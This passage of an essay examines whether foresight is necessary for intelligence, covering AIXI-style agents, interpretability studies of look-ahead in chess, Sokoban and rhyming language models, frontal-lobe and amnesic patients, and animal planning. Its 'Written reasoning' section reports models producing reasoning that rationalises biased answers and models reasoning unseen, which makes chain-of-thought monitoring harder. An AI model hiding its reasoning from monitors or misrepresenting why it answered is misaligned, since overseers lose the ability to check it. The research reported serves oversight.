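*Self-AIXI*, which Catt and colleagues introduced in 2023, lies between AIXI and AIQI. It has a world model, but it learns to predict its own behaviour instead of searching through every possible sequence of actions. For each action it could take now, it estimates the reward it would get if it then behaved as it usually does, and it picks the action with the highest estimate. With 10 possible actions, it evaluates only those 10, however many steps lie ahead.

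Hayashi and Takahashi describe Self-AIXI's self-prediction as a weighted mixture of possible policies. After each action, the policies that predicted it gain weight, as good explanations of the environment do. Each choice improves slightly on its usual behaviour and then becomes part of that behaviour, so the improvements accumulate.

At the junction, Self-AIXI may at first make the same mistake as AIQI, even with a perfect map. If it has nearly always turned left, it predicts that it will turn left again, so the bridge looks worthless. Once it has turned right a few times, it expects to turn right in future, and the bridge becomes attractive. An agent can therefore know what each action leads to without working out which sequence of actions it should take.

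Hayashi and Takahashi report that Self-AIXI eventually performs as well as AIXI under suitable conditions. Kim and Lee say the original proof of this made unjustified assumptions. They add occasional random actions to Self-AIXI and prove, without those assumptions, that the modified agent comes close to the best possible reward in the long run.

Self-AIXI gets rid of the search through long sequences of actions. Kim and Lee say it gets rid of planning, but it still plans in the basic sense, since it compares the predicted consequences of ten courses of action that differ in their first step. Someone who is deciding whether to take a job, and assumes they will carry on as usual either way, is also planning, although not very thoroughly.

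### Whether the results conflict

Richens and colleagues write that there is no "model-free path" to general agents, but Kim and Lee have built a model-free agent, AIQI, that succeeds in an extremely wide range of environments. The two results concern different kinds of competence. Richens and colleagues require an agent to do well at many goals in one environment. AIQI has a single goal, its reward, and can spend years practicing for it. It is general because it could learn to achieve this goal in almost any environment.

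An agent with one goal may need to know very little. The forum post *How much information does an optimal policy contain* gives the extreme case, a goal that any state satisfies. Every policy achieves this goal, so we learn nothing about the environment from knowing that a policy is perfect for it. Knowing that a policy is perfect for a detailed goal rules out many more of the environments the agent might be in.

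The results are also compatible if we give AIQI many goals. Suppose a screen shows it a new lever bet every day, and it gets a reward of 1 for winning. After enough practice, it will predict a reward of about 0.62 for the blue button when r is 2 and p is 0.3, because that is the chance of winning. If it does nearly as well as possible on all such bets, and the rewards come soon enough for its predictions to include them, we can work out the lever's odds from its choices. AIQI would then contain a world model in Richens and colleagues' sense, even though it chose every action by predicting reward.

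This is possible because their theorem is about the information in an agent's policy. They say it proves that the policy contains a world model, not that the agent uses it for planning or anything else. The theorem would also apply to a machine like Block's that looked up the right button for each bet in a list. The list would contain the lever's odds, but the machine would never calculate with them. The title of the conference version, *General agents need world models* (Richens, Everitt and Abel, 2025), is easy to misread as a claim that agents use these models. "Contain", in the title of the other version, fits the proof better.

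A predictor inside AIQI might model consequences even though AIQI as a whole doesn't. Kim and Lee put no limit on how a predictor makes its forecast. The most accurate one might simulate the lever, count the balls and output the expected reward. AIQI would use that number without any access to the simulation. So a proof that the agent needs no explicit model doesn't show that nothing inside it models consequences.

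### What each theorem supports

Whether these results favour foresight depends on how strictly we define it. The theorems also differ in kind. Richens and colleagues prove that any agent with a certain competence must have a particular feature, while Kim and Lee prove only that an agent can succeed with a particular design, so other designs might also work.

| Result | Meaning of "foresight" it bears on | What it establishes |
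|---|---|---|
| Conant and Ashby | None, since a fixed response to each state is enough | The simplest of the best regulators has a definite policy |
| Virgo and colleagues | Beliefs that an observer attributes, with or without any about the future | Every good regulator has them, but they may be trivial |
| Richens and colleagues | Having the information needed to predict what actions lead to | Necessary for doing well at many goals with several steps, but not for myopic goals |
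| Kim and Lee, on AIQI | Expecting an action to turn out well or badly | Enough for near-perfect reward in the long run |
| Kim and Lee, on Self-AIXI | Comparing what would follow from each possible next action | Also enough, without a search through longer plans |

AIQI is the hardest case to classify. It looks ahead in the sense that it chooses actions by predicting the reward it will receive over many steps. If foresight means expecting good or bad results and acting on that expectation, AIQI supports the claim that foresight is sufficient for success. The driver who takes the main road because it has usually gone well also has some foresight in this sense. But if foresight means modelling what will happen, AIQI shows that an agent can succeed at one goal in the long run without doing so explicitly. This second meaning is closer to ordinary use, since we would hardly say that someone foresaw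 a flood if they only felt that staying at home would turn out badly.

None of these theorems proves that a competent agent must plan, but there is a practical reason to expect planning in agents that can handle many goals. In an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, Cifuentes's formula for the number of goals with two alternatives gives roughly 10⁶⁰ at a depth of one, and the number grows exponentially with depth. No real agent could store an answer for each. A table of where each action leads from each state needs only 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 numbers, and an agent could use it to work out an answer for each new goal.

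A short rule, such as "wash the nearest dirty cup", can sometimes replace a huge list without any planning. For the lever, the rule is to bet on more than r balls whenever r is below the number expected from that many pulls. Applying the rule takes one multiplication and no simulation, but it requires knowing the lever's odds. An agent with many goals therefore has to store knowledge of consequences in some form, but the theorems don't establish how much it has to calculate from that knowledge before it acts.

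## Whether trained networks look ahead

Researchers can investigate how much a network calculates before it acts by reading and altering its *activations*, the numbers each layer computes as the network turns input into output. Networks that nobody designed to plan are the most informative, because if one looks ahead anyway, foresight probably helped it earn reward or predict text.

### Telling foresight from a pattern

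Being able to read a network's future output from its activations isn't enough to show foresight. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, imagine a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. Anyone who examined its activations could predict its output many steps ahead, even though the model isn't planning.

Researchers combine two tools. A *probe* is a simple formula trained to read some fact, such as a later chess move, from the network's activations. A successful probe shows that the information is there, but the network might never use it. In an *intervention*, researchers change the activations and test whether the network's behaviour changes to match.

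*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) divides planning into three parts that researchers can look for separately: forming possible sequences of actions, evaluating them by their predicted consequences, and acting on the result.

### Go and chess without search

DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero shows how much explicit search can add to a trained network. Its neural network gives each legal move a probability, and the full program uses the network to explore many continuations before it moves. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (Silver et al., 2017) reports an Elo rating of 5,185 for the full program and 3,055 for the bare network, which played the move it rated highest. Each 400 points on the Elo scale multiplies the odds of winning by ten, so this gap means odds of about 200,000 to one in the full program's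 favor.

The bare network was still strong, with a rating just below the 3,144 of AlphaGo Fan, an earlier version that used search and beat the European champion 5–0 in 2015. But the bare network's skill came from search. In training, the full program played against itself, and the network learned to predict the moves that the search favoured. LeCun's design similarly trains a fast policy to copy the results of planning.

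In *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* (2024), Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues trained a network to predict about 15 billion assessments of moves, which the chess engine Stockfish had produced from 10 million games. To play, the network estimates the chance of winning after each legal move and picks the move with the highest estimate. It reached a rating of 2,895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess. Chess games soon reach positions that nobody has played before, so the network can't have relied on memorised positions alone.

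But the network had trouble finishing games. In a winning position, several moves may each keep the chance of winning near 99%, and a player who judges every move afresh can keep switching between them without ever giving checkmate. When the five best moves all scored above 99%, the researchers let Stockfish choose the move.

Neither result shows that a network can play well without foresight, because it might look ahead within its own layers. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues tested this in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024). They studied Leela Chess Zero's network without its usual search, on puzzles that are hard to solve without considering later moves.

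Leela's network has a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares. The researchers ran it on a puzzle and on a slightly altered position, then copied one square's activations from the altered run into the original run, a technique called *activation patching*. If the network's choice of move changes, it was using whatever those activations represent. Patching the square where the network would move a piece on its next turn, after the opponent's reply, had an unusually large effect on its current choice. A probe could predict that later move from the network's activations with 92% accuracy.

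Jenner and colleagues examined only one line of play at a time, so they couldn't tell whether Leela compares alternatives, as planning requires. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found evidence that Leela considers several lines. The network processed information about positions up to seven moves ahead, although its look-ahead varied greatly from one position to another.

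A network can represent the winning line and still play a different move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats the tests on "forgotten" puzzles, which the network seems to solve in its middle layers but gets wrong in its final output. The paper attributes these mistakes to learned preferences that override the look-ahead.

### A Sokoban player trained without a model

Leela learned from games played with search, so a planner had shaped its training. Bush and colleagues studied a network that learned without a planner. It plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a walled 8 × 8 grid. The player can't pull a box, so pushing one into a corner can make the puzzle impossible.

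The network is model-free in the usual sense. It learned from reward over 250 million steps and has no built-in component for predicting the grid's next state. But it runs its calculations three times before each move, which gives it some opportunity to plan.

The researchers trained probes to predict, for every square, the direction from which the player will next step onto it, if ever, and the direction in which a box will next leave it. Both depend on what the player does later. Probes that used the network's activations did far better than probes that used the grid, so the network had computed much of its own future route. When the researchers drew the predictions as arrows, the arrows usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. The paths grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and the network sometimes replaced a short, unworkable path with a longer one.

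To test whether these paths guided the network's moves, the researchers built levels with a short route and a long one, either for the player or for a box. The network normally takes the short route. They altered its activations to mark the squares on that route as "never" and to point the first step towards the long route. The table shows how often the network then solved the level by the long route, and how often it did so after random changes of similar size to its activations.

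| Route and type of change | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player's route, probe's pattern | 95% | 90% | 99% |
| Player's route, random pattern | 34% | 30% | 28% |
| Box's route, probe's pattern | 56% | 73% | 81% |
| Box's route, random pattern | 32% | 31% | 4% |

Other evidence also supports the case for planning. When the researchers made the network stand still for five steps before playing, its planned paths became more accurate as it calculated. During training, this pause began to help the network solve extra levels at about the time its planned paths became readable. A pause would not help a network that relied only on stored habits. The network also changed its paths when walls appeared or disappeared partway through a level, as a planner would.

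The evidence is weakest on how the network evaluates plans, since it comes mainly from individual examples in which the network seems to reject a bad path. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a simple version of Pac-Man and in a different kind of network, but they leave open whether a generic agent would learn to plan in a generic environment. Grid puzzles may be unusually favourable, because this network has a set of activations for every square.

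"Model-free" therefore describes how people built this agent, and is a poor guide to what it computes, as may also be true of AIQI.

### Choosing a rhyme in advance

A language model writes one token at a time and can't go back, so choosing a rhyme before starting the line may help. In 2025 Anthropic researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

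According to *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026), the researchers found that activations representing "rabbit" were already present at the end of the first line, before the model had written any of the second. When they suppressed these activations, the model much more often chose another rhyme, such as "habit", and the words before it changed too, giving "His hunger was a powerful habit". Inserting activations for "green" could make the line end in "green", which doesn't rhyme.

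This is strong evidence of planning, but it comes from a few examples in one model that outsiders can't inspect. The evidence from 2026 work on open models is more mixed.

Hanna and Ameisen set two conditions for planning. The model must have an internal representation that causes it to produce a particular later word, and the representation must also shape the words leading up to it. For example, in "Someone who handles financial records is an accountant", the model must represent "accountant" before it can choose "an" over "a". Among five Qwen-3 models, those with up to 1.7 billion parameters always chose "a", and only the 14-billion-parameter model got more than 80% of the "an" cases right. Suppressing the activations for the planned word made "an" less likely, and multiplying them by five in cases the model had got wrong made it more likely.

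Smaller models sometimes could compute the answer but didn't use it in time to choose the right verb. Given a prompt in which four of five dogs had left, they could compute that one remained, but wrote "there are 1 dog".

Rhyming required looking further ahead, which the models mostly didn't do. When Hanna and Ameisen changed the activations for rhyming sounds at the end of the first line, the larger models produced a new rhyme up to about 40% of the time. But the earlier words in the second line didn't make the new rhyme any easier to reach. The models usually started that line with little planning and retrieved the rhyming sound near the end. Occasionally they selected a word slightly earlier, such as "night" before writing "in the night". Even in the 14-billion-parameter model, planning several tokens ahead was rare.

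Maar and colleagues, by contrast, call such planning universal after testing 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They shifted a model's activations at the end of the first line by the average difference between two rhyme groups. After a line ending in "wing", Gemma2 9B originally wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". With a shift towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". The researchers then removed the first line and the final word, and had the models complete what was left of the second line. All the models produced the original rhyme more often than chance, so the earlier words in the line led towards it.

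The two tests measure different things. Hanna and Ameisen kept pushing the model towards the new rhyme while it finished the line, which could hide a small contribution from the words in between. Maar and colleagues removed the other sources of the rhyme. In the model they traced most closely, the planned rhyme mainly affected words towards the end of the line. Both results are therefore compatible with planning that reaches a few words ahead but doesn't organise the whole line.

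### Looking back instead of ahead

A model could also rhyme by looking back at the first line when it needs the sound. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tried to separate these possibilities by replacing some of the model's activations with those from a first line that ends differently. They did this at either the last word, such as "fright", or the line break after it. Patching the last word is much like editing the poem, so a new rhyme reveals little about planning. If patching only the line break changes the rhyme, the model must already have carried information about the rhyme to that point.

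The table shows how often the second line took on the new rhyme when they patched every layer.

| Model | Patched at the last word | Patched at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75% | 2% |

Probes could detect the upcoming rhyme at the line break in the largest model of each family, but only Gemma 3 27B relied on that information there. The others relied on the first line instead. In ordinary text, probes predicting eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing common words, so the information probes could detect was specific to rhyming.

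Maar and colleagues could change the rhyme at the last word in all their models, but changing it at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma 3 27B, which weakens the claim that planning is universal. Their evidence about the words leading up to the rhyme still stands, because a model that keeps attending to "fright" can prepare for "night" without having selected it before starting the line.

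Findings about rhyme may also not apply to other writing. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026) reports that an exhaustive search of other subjects, including code and cooking, found none where its method could locate a plan. This is apparently because rhymes form distinct groups of sounds inside a model, and these subjects have no equivalent. Models might still plan a program in a form that the method can't detect.

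Hanna and Ameisen suggest why predicting text might not teach much planning. During pretraining, a model that fails to predict "an" still receives the correct "an" before it has to predict "accountant", so its poor preparation does little harm to its later predictions. A model that learns by reinforcement from its own output has to continue from its own earlier words, including any mistakes. Maar and colleagues found that further training to follow instructions goes with stronger planning, which is consistent with this idea but doesn't isolate the cause. Planning also increased with model size in these studies, and today's leading models are much more capable than the ones tested, so we can't infer much about them from the rarity of long-range planning in a 14-billion-parameter model.

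### Written reasoning

Leading models can also write out their reasoning before they answer, which researchers call a *chain of thought*. For example, a model booking a journey might write that the early flight would miss a connection and the late one would require a hotel, and then choose the train. If this comparison determines the booking, the model is planning, even though it does so in text. But not all written reasoning is planning. A model that writes out a long multiplication works step by step without considering the consequences of any action.

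The written reasoning may also not determine the answer. Maar and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers biased models towards wrong answers, and the models frequently wrote reasoning that justified those answers. In such cases, the model may have settled on the answer before writing the argument. This resembles choosing a rhyme and then writing towards it, but a reader would be wrong to think that the argument produced the choice. One check is to change a step in the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. If the step now says that the early flight makes its connection, and the model still books the train with no other reason to prefer it, the comparison probably wasn't guiding the choice.

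Models are also getting better at reasoning without writing anything down. Jeffrey Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) studied this ability at OpenAI in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* It improved as the pretrained model's perplexity fell, and some changes to the network's architecture improved it further. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could also increase a model's control over what its written reasoning shows. The researchers consider both abilities imperfect indicators, but expect more intelligent models to become harder to monitor through their chains of thought.

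draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence that better text prediction goes with better unwritten reasoning. If that relationship holds, the sharp fall in OpenAI's perplexity that Cotra and Denain analysed should have brought a large gain in this ability. Safety researchers have already noticed that GPT-6 Astra reasons less in visible text, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*.

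One argument against unwritten planning is that a language model does a fixed amount of computation per token, which limits how many possibilities it can consider. Writing out the plan removes much of this limit, because each extra token adds computation. The model's architecture can also loosen the limit. draganover notes reports that Astra is a *looped transformer*, a network that passes its activations through the same layers repeatedly, as the Sokoban player does before each move.

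Reasoning isn't necessarily planning, whether or not a model writes out its steps. A model that multiplies two numbers in a single step does a hidden calculation without looking ahead. Jeffrey Wang and colleagues measured how well models solve problems without written steps, but a correct answer doesn't show whether the model compared several courses of action. Testing that would take an experiment like the one on Sokoban, in which researchers identify a possible plan, change it and observe whether the model carries out the new one.

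### What would show that foresight is necessary

The Sokoban result shows that foresight can develop without anyone building it in, at least where mistakes are permanent and every level is different. This makes it more plausible that training on demanding tasks will produce planners. The result doesn't prove that good play requires planning, because another network might succeed in a different way.

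A direct test would remove a network's look-ahead and measure how much competence remains. Even a large loss would show only that this network depended on look-ahead, since others might do as well without it. To make a stronger case that look-ahead is necessary, researchers would have to train many networks while preventing them from looking ahead, and find that none reached a high standard. The chess network trained on Stockfish's assessments doesn't provide this test, because nothing prevented it from learning to look ahead internally.

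Rhyming shows that foresight isn't necessary for every task that seems to call for it. Llama 3.1 70B can produce rhymes while making almost no use of the information at the line break. But failing to find a plan is weaker evidence than finding one, since probes detect only what researchers train them to detect, and interventions test only the places researchers choose. The theorem that a world model can be recovered from a general agent's choices doesn't resolve this uncertainty, because it doesn't establish how the agent uses that model.

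It is also unclear how often foresight matters in the networks that have it. Jenner and colleagues chose chess puzzles that favour looking ahead, and they don't know how Leela combines foresight with simpler rules in ordinary positions. Leela might look ahead on most moves or only in sharp tactical positions, where a single mistake can lose the game.

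## Whether foresight and intelligence come apart in people and animals

Injury or surgery that damages certain parts of the brain can impair a person's ability to plan or to imagine the future, while their scores on intelligence tests stay normal.

### High scores and unfinished errands

In 1940 the psychologist Donald Hebb and the surgeon Wilder Penfield described K.M., a 27-year-old man who had lost both frontal lobes, the front part of the brain, in an operation for epilepsy. According to *Hebb and Cattell*, a history of intelligence research, his IQ was 83 before the operation and 94 afterwards. Practice may explain some of the gain, since he took the tests up to four more times. Hebb and Penfield thought the tests were inadequate, and didn't conclude that the frontal lobes have nothing to do with intelligence. They suggested studying how well such patients plan and organise their affairs.

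*Deficits in strategy application following frontal lobe damage in man* (Shallice and Burgess, 1991) describes three people with head injuries who scored well on tests of intelligence, language and perception. Two of them also did well on standard tests of frontal lobe function. All three then took two tests that required them to fit several simple jobs into 15 to 30 minutes. In one, they had to describe a route, do sums and name pictures. There wasn't time to finish everything, so the sensible plan was to do a little of each. In the other, they had to run errands on a shopping street, such as buying a loaf of bread. All three had severe difficulty, typically because they spent too long on one job.

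Shallice and Burgess ruled out poor memory and lack of motivation. They argued that the patients could form an intention but couldn't bring it back to mind unless something around them prompted it. Someone with this problem might mean to post a letter after buying bread, then never think of it again if there was no postbox in sight.

If so, these patients may foresee consequences well and still fail to act on what they foresee. A study of frontal-lobe patients in *First Brazilian Symposium of Frontotemporal Lobar Degeneration* is consistent with this. On an adapted test of this kind, patients with damage on the left side failed because they broke the rules as they went along, not because of their strategies.

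IQs may also have appeared normal after frontal damage because older tests measured too little *fluid intelligence*, the ability to reason about new problems. *A Meta-Analysis of Relationships between Measures of Wisconsin Card Sorting and Intelligence* calls this explanation controversial because one research group found no link between frontal damage and scores on a reasoning test. But in *The Influence of Fluid Intelligence, Executive Functions and Premorbid Intelligence on Memory*, frontal patients scored 0.46 standard deviations lower than healthy people on fluid intelligence, which would be about 7 points on an IQ scale.

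Lower fluid intelligence explains some of these patients' difficulties, but apparently not their trouble with errands. *The relationship between executive functions and fluid intelligence in schizophrenia* summarises several studies of patients with frontal damage or disease. Once the researchers adjusted for fluid intelligence, the patients did as well as healthy people at sorting cards by a changing rule and at listing words, although the study that found the 7-point gap still found a deficit in listing words. The patients still had more difficulty managing several tasks. *Fluid intelligence and naturalistic task impairments after focal brain lesions* (Smith, Pinasco and colleagues, 2022) describes the same pattern in earlier work. Organising an afternoon therefore seems to require something that reasoning tests don't measure.

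### People who cannot imagine tomorrow

A man known as K.C. had a motorcycle accident in 1981 that destroyed nearly all of his hippocampus, a brain structure important for memory. *Memory as Social Glue* reports that his general intellectual ability, language, working memory and executive functions were intact. He still knew most of the facts he had learned before the accident, including facts about himself. But he couldn't relive any event from his life, and the psychologist Endel Tulving reported in 1985 that he couldn't imagine one in his future either. According to *Eliminating episodic memory?*, this case suggested that remembering and imagining depend on closely related processes.

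H.M., another patient with amnesia, seems to have had the same difficulty. When someone asked him in 1992 what he would do the next day, he replied "whatever is beneficial", according to *Memory, Imagination, and Predicting the Future*.

K.C.'s injuries were so widespread that nobody could tell which had affected his ability to imagine the future. In 2007 Demis Hassabis and his colleagues tested five people with amnesia whose damage was mainly to the hippocampus, asking them to imagine scenes, such as lying on a white sandy beach in a tropical bay, and describe them in detail. *From memory to prospection* reports that healthy people described rich, connected scenes, while the patients' scenes lacked spatial coherence and some patients could imagine only the sky. *The role of the hippocampus in flexible cognition and social behavior* cites two further studies with similar results.

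Some people with hippocampal damage can still imagine the future. Maguire, Vargha-Khadem and Hassabis (2010), in *Imagining fictitious and future experiences*, discuss a patient called P01, who had dense amnesia and had lost half the volume of both hippocampi but could imagine the future normally. Scans showed activity in the remaining hippocampal tissue, which may explain this ability. Most people whose damage dates from very early in life can also imagine future events. Patient HC had seemed unable to, but Hurley, Maguire and Vargha-Khadem (2011), in *Patient HC with developmental amnesia can construct future scenarios*, tested her again and found that she could.

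It is also unclear how much foresight the impaired patients had lost. In *Counterfactual thinking in patients with amnesia*, Mullally and Maguire (2014) asked people with hippocampal damage to work out how events might have gone differently. The patients did about as well as healthy people, reordering events and recombining their parts to find plausible alternatives. Planning probably depends more on this kind of reasoning than on vivid mental images. You can work out, without picturing yourself on the platform, that missing the eight o'clock train means missing a meeting. K.C.'s case is therefore good evidence that someone can be intelligent without imagining their own future, but weaker evidence that they can be intelligent without foresight.

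### Waiting for a larger reward

Psychologists also study how healthy people weigh the future, usually by offering them a choice between less money now and more money later. In *Episodic future thinking predicts differences in delay discounting*, people chose 70 times between 100 yuan after a delay of 7 to 120 days and a smaller amount at once. Someone who values 100 yuan in 30 days the same as 80 yuan now has a daily discount factor of about 0.993, because 0.993³⁰ is roughly 0.8. If they valued it the same as 50 yuan now, the factor would be about 0.977.

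People with higher intelligence scores tend to be more willing to wait for rewards. *Individual Differences in Intertemporal Choice* reports that Shamosh and Gray combined 24 studies in 2008 and found a correlation of −0.23 between intelligence and how steeply people discounted later rewards. The type of intelligence test made no clear difference, but the correlation was weaker when participants had only a chance of receiving real money. An early experiment in which children could wait for better candy found a correlation of similar strength, 0.29, between intelligence and self-control.

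A correlation of 0.23 accounts for only about 5% of the differences in patience between people. If intelligence and patience both follow a bell curve, about 57% of people with above-average intelligence would be more patient than average, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated. *Association of cognition with temporal discounting in community based older persons* (2012) found the same tendency among nearly 400 older people without dementia, after allowing for age, sex, education, income and illness. Its estimate doesn't revise Shamosh and Gray's figure because it is on a different scale.

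Even a much stronger correlation would be weak evidence about foresight, because the experimenter tells participants both amounts and both dates, so they don't have to predict anything. The task mainly measures how much they value later money. As with the two paths, taking the earlier reward isn't necessarily short-sighted. A tenant may take the 80 yuan because they foresee needing it for rent due tomorrow.

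### Breakfast for jays

Animals might show the opposite combination, foresight without much general intelligence. Scrub-jays, members of the crow family, hide food and come back for it later. In 2007 Raby and colleagues tested whether the birds hide food to plan for the next day.

*Time in mind*, a review of research on time and memory, describes an experiment in which eight jays learned that they would get breakfast if they spent the night in one room but not in another. During this period they had only powdered food, which they couldn't hide, so they had no chance to learn where hiding food was useful. One evening, they unexpectedly got whole pieces of food. They hid about 16.3 pieces in the room without breakfast and 5.4 in the other, even though they weren't hungry. *Episodic memory in animals?* describes a second experiment, in which one room offered peanuts in the morning and the other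 offered kibble. The jays tended to store each food in the room that would lack it.

These results are hard to explain by rewards for hiding food, but the jays may just hide more food wherever they have previously gone without, a useful habit that requires no thought about tomorrow. *Testing two competing hypotheses for Eurasian jays’ caching for the future* (2021) set up a situation in which this habit and planning would lead to different choices. The birds spread their food roughly evenly, which fitted neither explanation and cast doubt on how reliable the effect is, at least in that species.

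Critics have also questioned what the jays anticipated. *Indicators and Criteria of Consciousness in Animals and Intelligent Machines* reports that Thomas Suddendorf and Michael Corballis objected to a related experiment because the birds didn't prefer to store the food they would want more later. And if jays do plan, they may plan only for stored food, which would make their foresight as narrow as a chess program's.

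### Ravens and the value of a stone

Ravens don't normally use tools or barter, so specialised instincts are less likely to explain success at either. In 2017 Can Kabadayi and Mathias Osvath taught ravens to get food by putting a stone into an apparatus, and to exchange a bottle cap for food with a person. The birds also handled other objects that never got them food. The researchers then let each raven choose between one useful object and three useless ones, 15 minutes before it had a chance to use its choice.

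The ravens chose the useful object far more often than the 25% expected by chance. When the researchers added a small piece of food to the choices, the birds usually passed up the food. They were nearly perfect in the last two parts of the study, one of which had a 17-hour delay. In a similar experiment in 2006, Nicholas Mulcahy and Josep Call found that bonobos and orangutans saved a tool they would need 1 or 14 hours later.

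Lind (2018), in *What can associative learning do for planning?*, showed that a simulated animal could do much the same without considering the future at all. It learns two kinds of value, one for taking an action when it sees a particular thing, and one for the sight of the thing itself. After each step, both are updated by the same rule:

new value = old value + 0.2 × (value of what came next − old value)

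The value of what came next includes any food and the value the animal has learned to attach to the next thing it sees. Suppose the food is worth 6. The first time the animal uses a stone to get food from the apparatus, the value of seeing the apparatus rises from 0 to 1.2. It rises to 2.16 the second time and 2.93 the third, and keeps approaching 6. Picking up a stone then gains value too, because it leads to the apparatus. Animal trainers use the same effect when they reward a dog with a click it has learned to associate with food.

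To choose, the simulated animal turns these values into probabilities:

chance of an action = e^(its value) ÷ sum of e^(value) over all the actions available

If taking the stone has a value of 5 and taking each of three useless objects has a value of 1, the animal takes the stone 95% of the time. Adding a snack worth 2 reduces this only to 91%. The animal passes up the snack because the stone has become more attractive, though this can look like resisting temptation. A long delay makes little difference, because animals remember such values for a long time.

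Lind put 500 simulated animals through the training and tests of each study. They chose the useful objects well above chance, and the simulated ravens did better than the simulated apes, as in the real experiments. The ravens had more training, including practice with the useless objects. When Lind stopped the simulated animals from learning to value the sight of things, they no longer learned to choose the useful object and increasingly took the snack. The full model underestimated how well the ravens did with stones. It also overestimated how often two apes would bring back a tool in a control test, where they would get food for returning it but no longer needed to use it. They brought it back only 2 times out of 16.

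The simulated animal resembles the habitual agent that takes the better of two paths because of a stored value. Osvath and Kabadayi defined flexible planning as making decisions about a future one can't currently sense, in areas where one has no special predisposition. Lind points out that his model satisfies this definition even though it can't simulate different outcomes. The definition is therefore too weak to establish foresight.

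Lind's result doesn't show that real ravens learn this way. *Macphail's Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence* argues that association can't explain everything birds do. Chicks with no relevant experience, for instance, can get around a barrier by first moving away from what they want. That is evidence of another mechanism, but an inborn ability to take detours doesn't necessarily involve planning.

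A later experiment was harder to pass by association. In Boeckle, Schiestl and colleagues' *New Caledonian crows plan for specific future tool use* (2020), crows saw an apparatus with food in it, chose one of five objects 5 minutes later, and could use the apparatus 10 minutes after that. The objects included a tool that had been useful before but was wrong for this apparatus. The crows picked the right tool. Suddendorf and Alex Taylor, two of the three critics of the raven study, also worked on this one.

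The crows can't have chosen a tool just because it was generally valuable, but they might have learned to value a different tool after seeing each apparatus. Lind recommends withholding rewards during the test so that animals can't learn the right answer as they go. Researchers could also change the value of the food beforehand and see whether the animal's first choice changes.

### What intelligence tests leave out

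The patients who couldn't organise their errands are the strongest evidence here that foresight isn't the whole of intelligence. They could reason, use language and solve the problems on an intelligence test, and it would be odd to deny that any of this took intelligence. It is less clear that they were fully intelligent. During an intelligence test, the examiner chooses each problem, says when to start and moves on to the next one. These patients find it hard to do this for themselves, so a normal score can't show that they have no intellectual deficit.

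Some intelligence tests include planning. *Executive Functioning in Different Types of Reading Disabilities* measured it with mazes from the third edition of the Wechsler test for children. The Cognitive Assessment System, which J. P. Das helped to develop, has a planning scale. *Associative Cognitive Factors of Math Problems in Students Diagnosed With Developmental Dyscalculia* describes the scale's tasks as finding two identical numbers in a row, filling in codes from a key, and joining scattered numbers or letters in order. A good strategy helps with all of these tasks, but they are very different from organizing an afternoon in town.

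The psychologist Stanley Porteus had tried to fill this gap a century ago. In 1912 and 1913 he studied children in special classes in Melbourne and found that Binet's test often misjudged them. Some children with high scores were constantly in trouble, while others with the same scores as their classmates did far better at practical work such as shoemaking and cooking. Porteus (1923), in *Studies in Mental Deviations*, describes the printed mazes he designed in response:

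1. The child can see the whole maze, and so can plan a route by eye before drawing it with a pencil.
2. As soon as the child notices a mistake, the examiner hands over a clean copy and the child starts again. Most mazes allow two attempts, and the hardest allow four.
3. Success on the last permitted attempt earns half credit. There is no time limit, because Porteus thought that timing would make careful children rush.
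4. The mazes get harder with age, so the result is a mental age that the examiner can compare with the one from Binet's test.

Porteus compared the two tests in 943 Melbourne schoolchildren, one age group at a time. The correlations ranged from 0.24 to 0.61 for boys and from 0.41 to 0.75 for girls. However, maze scores can be unreliable. Tuvblad, May and colleagues (2016), in *Heritability and Longitudinal Stability of Planning and Behavioral Disinhibition*, retested 22 pairs of twins aged about 10, and the two sets of maze ages correlated at only 0.33. A test that inconsistent can't be expected to correlate above √0.33, or about 0.57, with anything else. Some of Porteus's correlations were higher, so his version was probably more consistent, but much of the gap between the two tests could still come from chance variation in the scores rather than from a difference between planning and intelligence.

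He also compared both tests with ratings of how well 100 people coped socially. The ratings correlated at 0.67 with the mazes, and at 0.62 and 0.60 with two versions of Binet's test. Averaging the maze age with the result from the first Binet version raised the correlation to 0.77. Together, the two tests could account for 59% of the variation in social ratings, compared with 38% for that Binet version alone. By Carnap's standard of fruitfulness, this is a good reason to measure planning alongside the abilities in ordinary tests.

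That the Porteus mazes predicted social success is a weaker reason to count planning as part of intelligence. Porteus wrote that the mazes test "the tendency, not the ability" to use foresight, so a child who could plan well but was too impulsive to do so would get a low score. Social success depends on temperament too, which may be why the mazes predicted it. Scores also depend on upbringing. Porteus treated the low scores of older Aboriginal Australian children as a characteristic of their race, but a pencil-and-paper test couldn't establish that for children whose experience of schooling was so different.

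In everyday speech, people tend to distinguish intelligence from foresight. They readily describe a friend as brilliant but hopeless at organising her life, without doubting her brilliance. But they would probably hesitate to call her brilliant if she couldn't carry out even a simple plan without someone there to prompt her.

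## What current tests of AI say about foresight

People increasingly give AI systems a whole job and come back when it is finished. Many tests of AI now work the same way, so they resemble the errands that Shallice and Burgess's patients failed at more than they resemble an IQ test. Whether a high score on such a test shows foresight depends on what the job requires.

### Task time horizons

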